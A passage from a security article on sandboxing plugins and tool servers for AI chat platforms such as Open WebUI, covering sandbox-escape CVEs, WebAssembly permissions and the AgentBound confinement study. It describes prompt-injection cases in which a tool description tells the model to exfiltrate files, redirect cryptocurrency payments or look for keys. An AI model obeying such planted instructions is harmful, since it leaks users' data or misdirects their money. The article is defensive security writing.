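- In January, NVD's *CVE-2026-0863 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reported that a user with basic permissions could escape by using Python's ordinary features for formatting text and handling errors.
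- In February, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026) recorded another escape through the same Code node.
- A third was possible because the restrictions left some built-in Python objects within reach, according to Positive Technologies' *N8N · N8N · CVE-2026-27494*.
- In June, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) recorded a fourth, which the developers fixed in version 2.22.4 and in updates to two older series.

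The consequences depended on where the code was running. According to NVD, the January flaw could give an attacker control of the whole n8n instance in internal mode, but only of the sidecar container in external mode. NVD gives n8n's official Docker image as an example of external mode, but n8n's guide describes operators adding the second container themselves, so it is worth checking which mode an installation uses. The container limited the damage after the filter failed, but Positive Technologies warns that an attacker in the sidecar might still interfere with other people's tasks on the same runner.

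A filter can still catch mistakes, and it slows attacks. But an operator should choose the container assuming that somebody will get past the filter.

### Plugins compiled to WebAssembly

A Python filter tries to take abilities away from a program that can do everything, while WebAssembly starts with a restricted program and lets abilities be added. WebAssembly is a compact format for programs that run inside a virtual machine. A WebAssembly module has its own memory and no built-in way to open a file or a network connection. It can do these things only through any *host functions* the surrounding program provides.

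Plugins for Owncast, the live video server, work this way. Authors can write ordinary JavaScript or Python, and Owncast runs it on an interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. Each time a plugin calls a sensitive host function, Owncast checks that it has the necessary permission. A plugin that fetched the weather would need the `network.fetch` permission and the address of the weather service. If its author turned malicious, the plugin could return false forecasts, but it couldn't read the server's database or contact another site.

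Owncast also limits each plugin to 64 MiB of working memory and half a second to respond to an event. A plugin that filters chat messages gets 50 milliseconds per message, and Owncast switches it off after five failures in a row. On Open WebUI, by contrast, a badly written Tool can stall the whole server.

Permissions can still allow too much. Owncast's `ui.modify` lets a plugin add scripts to the page that viewers load. Those scripts run in viewers' browsers, outside the WebAssembly sandbox, and Open WebUI's history shows how dangerous a script in an administrator's browser can be. Administrators should probably grant this permission as cautiously as one that sounds much more powerful.

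The sandbox's protection also depends on how it connects to the host. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports flaws in sandboxes built with Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly. The flaws affected seven products and potentially exposed sensitive resources on the host.

Owncast's design would be hard for Open WebUI to adopt now because many Open WebUI plugins import the platform's own functions or write directly to its database. A sandbox that still allowed this would protect very little.

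### Tools on external servers

Open WebUI recommends an external tool server that uses OpenAPI or MCP for work that needs what it calls "hard isolation". Tool code on that server has no direct access to the chats, the signing key or the database.

Let $A_t$ be the right to change the code of a tool server, $S_t$ a shell under that server's account, and $S$ a shell under Open WebUI's. Then

$$A_t \succeq S_t \qquad \text{but usually} \qquad A_t \not\succeq S$$

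When tools run on a separate server, the right to write them still amounts to shell access, but on the tool server instead of the chat server. This separation no longer protects the chat server if the tool server holds a credential for it, such as an administrator's API key.

The benefit of the move therefore depends on how little the tool server can access. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* advises developers to treat every MCP server as production software and to request only the access it needs. A malicious author would gain little from a ticket-search server that can read only one team's tickets, but may gain more from one with the ticket system's administrator password than from the chat server.

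The tool server also has to check who is calling it, and many don't. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) divides MCP servers into three groups. Some perform no checks. Many authorise access once and store the result without tying it to a caller, so a later caller can use somebody else's approval. A smaller number tie the authorisation to the caller and ask again for each new one. On a chat platform with 200 users, the first two designs recreate the confused deputy problem on the new server.

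Wherever the tool runs, a malicious author can also still put instructions for the model in its results.

Anyone who can edit an external tool's code repository or log in to the machine it runs on may be able to change the tool's code. Open WebUI's permissions page doesn't show who these people are, so the company also has to review who has access to the repository and the machine.

### Confining MCP servers by declared capabilities

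*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) automates much of the work of setting up a well-restricted container for every tool server. It borrows an idea from Android, where an app declares which parts of the phone it needs. Each MCP server comes with a manifest that lists the kinds of access it requires, such as reading files, reading environment variables or connecting to the network.

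At startup, the user approves the server's specific permissions, such as which folder it may read and which web address it may contact. AgentBound then runs the server in a container that holds only that folder and the approved settings, with a firewall that blocks every other address. The server's code doesn't need to change.

Suppose an agent writes documentation using a file server and a web server. An attacker has changed a tool's description to instruct the model to empty each file after reading it and send the contents to the attacker's site. Even if the model follows these instructions, the file server can only read the source code, and the web server can only contact the approved documentation site.

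To test whether such manifests are practical, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 models write them for 296 popular MCP servers. Generating two versions of each manifest cost about $99 in total. 83% of the servers needed the network and 74% needed to read files, but only a small minority needed to run system commands, so most could lose that ability and still work normally.

The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on only 21 manifests. The researchers sent 96 to the servers' developers, who never responded to 71 and accepted 17 of the 21 on which they gave a verdict. The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated ones matched these on 787 of 816 entries, or 96.4%. That percentage makes the generated manifests look more accurate than they are, because most servers need only a few of the listed capabilities and agreement on the rest is easy. Twenty-eight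 of the 48 manifests matched exactly. Most of the errors were omissions, which would break a feature rather than leave a dangerous permission in place.

Bühler and colleagues then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped the attacks in eight of them and some of the attacks in a ninth. The attacks in the other five didn't need any forbidden access. In one, the description of a server that tells the time contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments, which the model would make through a different, legitimate server. In another, the attacker tampered with a query to a database that the server needed in order to work.

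| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | 8 of 14 servers, and part of a ninth |
| Generated manifests that matched handwritten ones exactly | 28 of 48 |
| Extra time to start a server | About 90 to 430 milliseconds |
| Extra time per operation | 0.6 milliseconds on a Mac, 0.3 on Linux |

This kind of confinement adds tiny delays compared with the time a model takes to answer, so speed is not a good reason to avoid it.

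AgentBound depends on Docker and the Linux kernel, so a flaw in either could still let a server escape its container. It also downloads and installs the server's package before it turns on the firewall, so a malicious package that runs code during installation might be able to send out any data already in the container.

AgentBound can't restrict Open WebUI's own Tools separately, because its folder and network restrictions apply to a whole container, and a Tool shares its container with the rest of the platform.

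### Reading the code

If a plugin has to run in the backend process, somebody should read its code first, and nobody should install code they don't understand. Open WebUI advises administrators to look for connections to unfamiliar sites, code that reads the data folder or environment variables, and anything deliberately hard to read. They should also check that the code does only what its description claims. A translation button, for example, doesn't need to open the database.

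This will catch crude attacks and many honest mistakes, such as a key typed into the code, but a careful attacker can hide things better. Bühler and colleagues tested a tampered server that connects to Google Maps. Its code first names Google's real address, then swaps it for one built from lists of numbers. An administrator who searched the file for web addresses would find only Google's. The numbers are a warning sign, but only to someone who reads that far and wonders why a map tool needs them.

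Stars and featured listings are no substitute for reviewing a plugin's code, because people can like a plugin without reading the code. Open WebUI's introduction to plugins recommends Vision Bridge, a Filter that was four days old when the article appeared. Nothing suggests that Vision Bridge is harmful, but four days is little time for anyone to discover a problem.

A listing also keeps its popularity when its code changes, so popularity doesn't show that the current version is safe. In a *rug pull*, an author offers a harmless tool, waits until people trust it, and then makes it harmful. Bühler and colleagues describe a weather server that changes its tool's description after the third call so that the agent looks for keys. Open WebUI's advice to try plugins on a test instance first is good, but two test calls wouldn't have revealed this change.

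Reviewers therefore have to review the code again after every change, even one by an honest author. Open WebUI's version history lets them read only the differences, but it is safer to keep the approved copy where a Tool's code can't alter it.

Owncast automates part of this. When an administrator enables a plugin, the server records its current permissions. If an update adds permissions, the old version keeps running until an administrator approves the new one. An update that adds none takes effect immediately, however much its code has changed. That risk is acceptable because the permissions still limit the new code. Open WebUI's Tools have no such limits, so even a one-line update is worth reviewing.

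### One database lookup, built three ways

Suppose the invented company wants its staff to be able to ask the model whether a customer's order has shipped. The tool takes an order number, looks it up in the company's order database and returns the status. The company could build it in any of these ways:

- **In-process Tool.** A Tool Builder writes it in Open WebUI's editor, and it signs in to the database with the account that the company's web shop uses, which can read and change every order.
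- **Separate container.** The same code runs as a small tool server in its own container, on the same machine as Open WebUI. It has a non-root account, no shared folders and a firewall that lets it connect only to the database. It still uses the web shop's account.
- **External service.** The tool server runs on another machine, with the same firewall rule. It has its own database account, which can read order numbers, statuses and delivery dates and can't change anything.

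The table shows what a malicious author would gain from each.

| What the author could do | In-process Tool | Separate container | External service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everybody's chats and the platform's keys | Yes | No, barring an escape | No |
| Become an administrator of Open WebUI | Yes | No, barring an escape | No |
| Connect to other internal systems | Yes | Only the database | Only the database |
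| Read customers' names and addresses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change or delete orders | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copy the status of every order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Record what colleagues look up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Return false answers or hidden instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The container protects Open WebUI and the narrow account protects the orders, but the company could combine them differently. Giving the in-process Tool a read-only account would take a database administrator a few minutes and stop the Tool from deleting orders with that account, but it would leave the chats exposed. Using the narrow account in the local container would give nearly all the protection of the external service. Running the service on a second machine mainly helps if somebody escapes from the container, because Open WebUI isn't on that machine.

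In all three versions the author can copy every order's status, since the tool has to be able to look up any order. The database would have to enforce any limit on lookups, because the author could delete a limit in the tool's own code.

The last two columns also apply only if the author has no other way to run code on the chat server. If the company moves the lookup to an external service but leaves `workspace.tools` on for its Tool Builders, any of them can still write a second Tool in the editor and reach everything in the first column except, perhaps, the orders.
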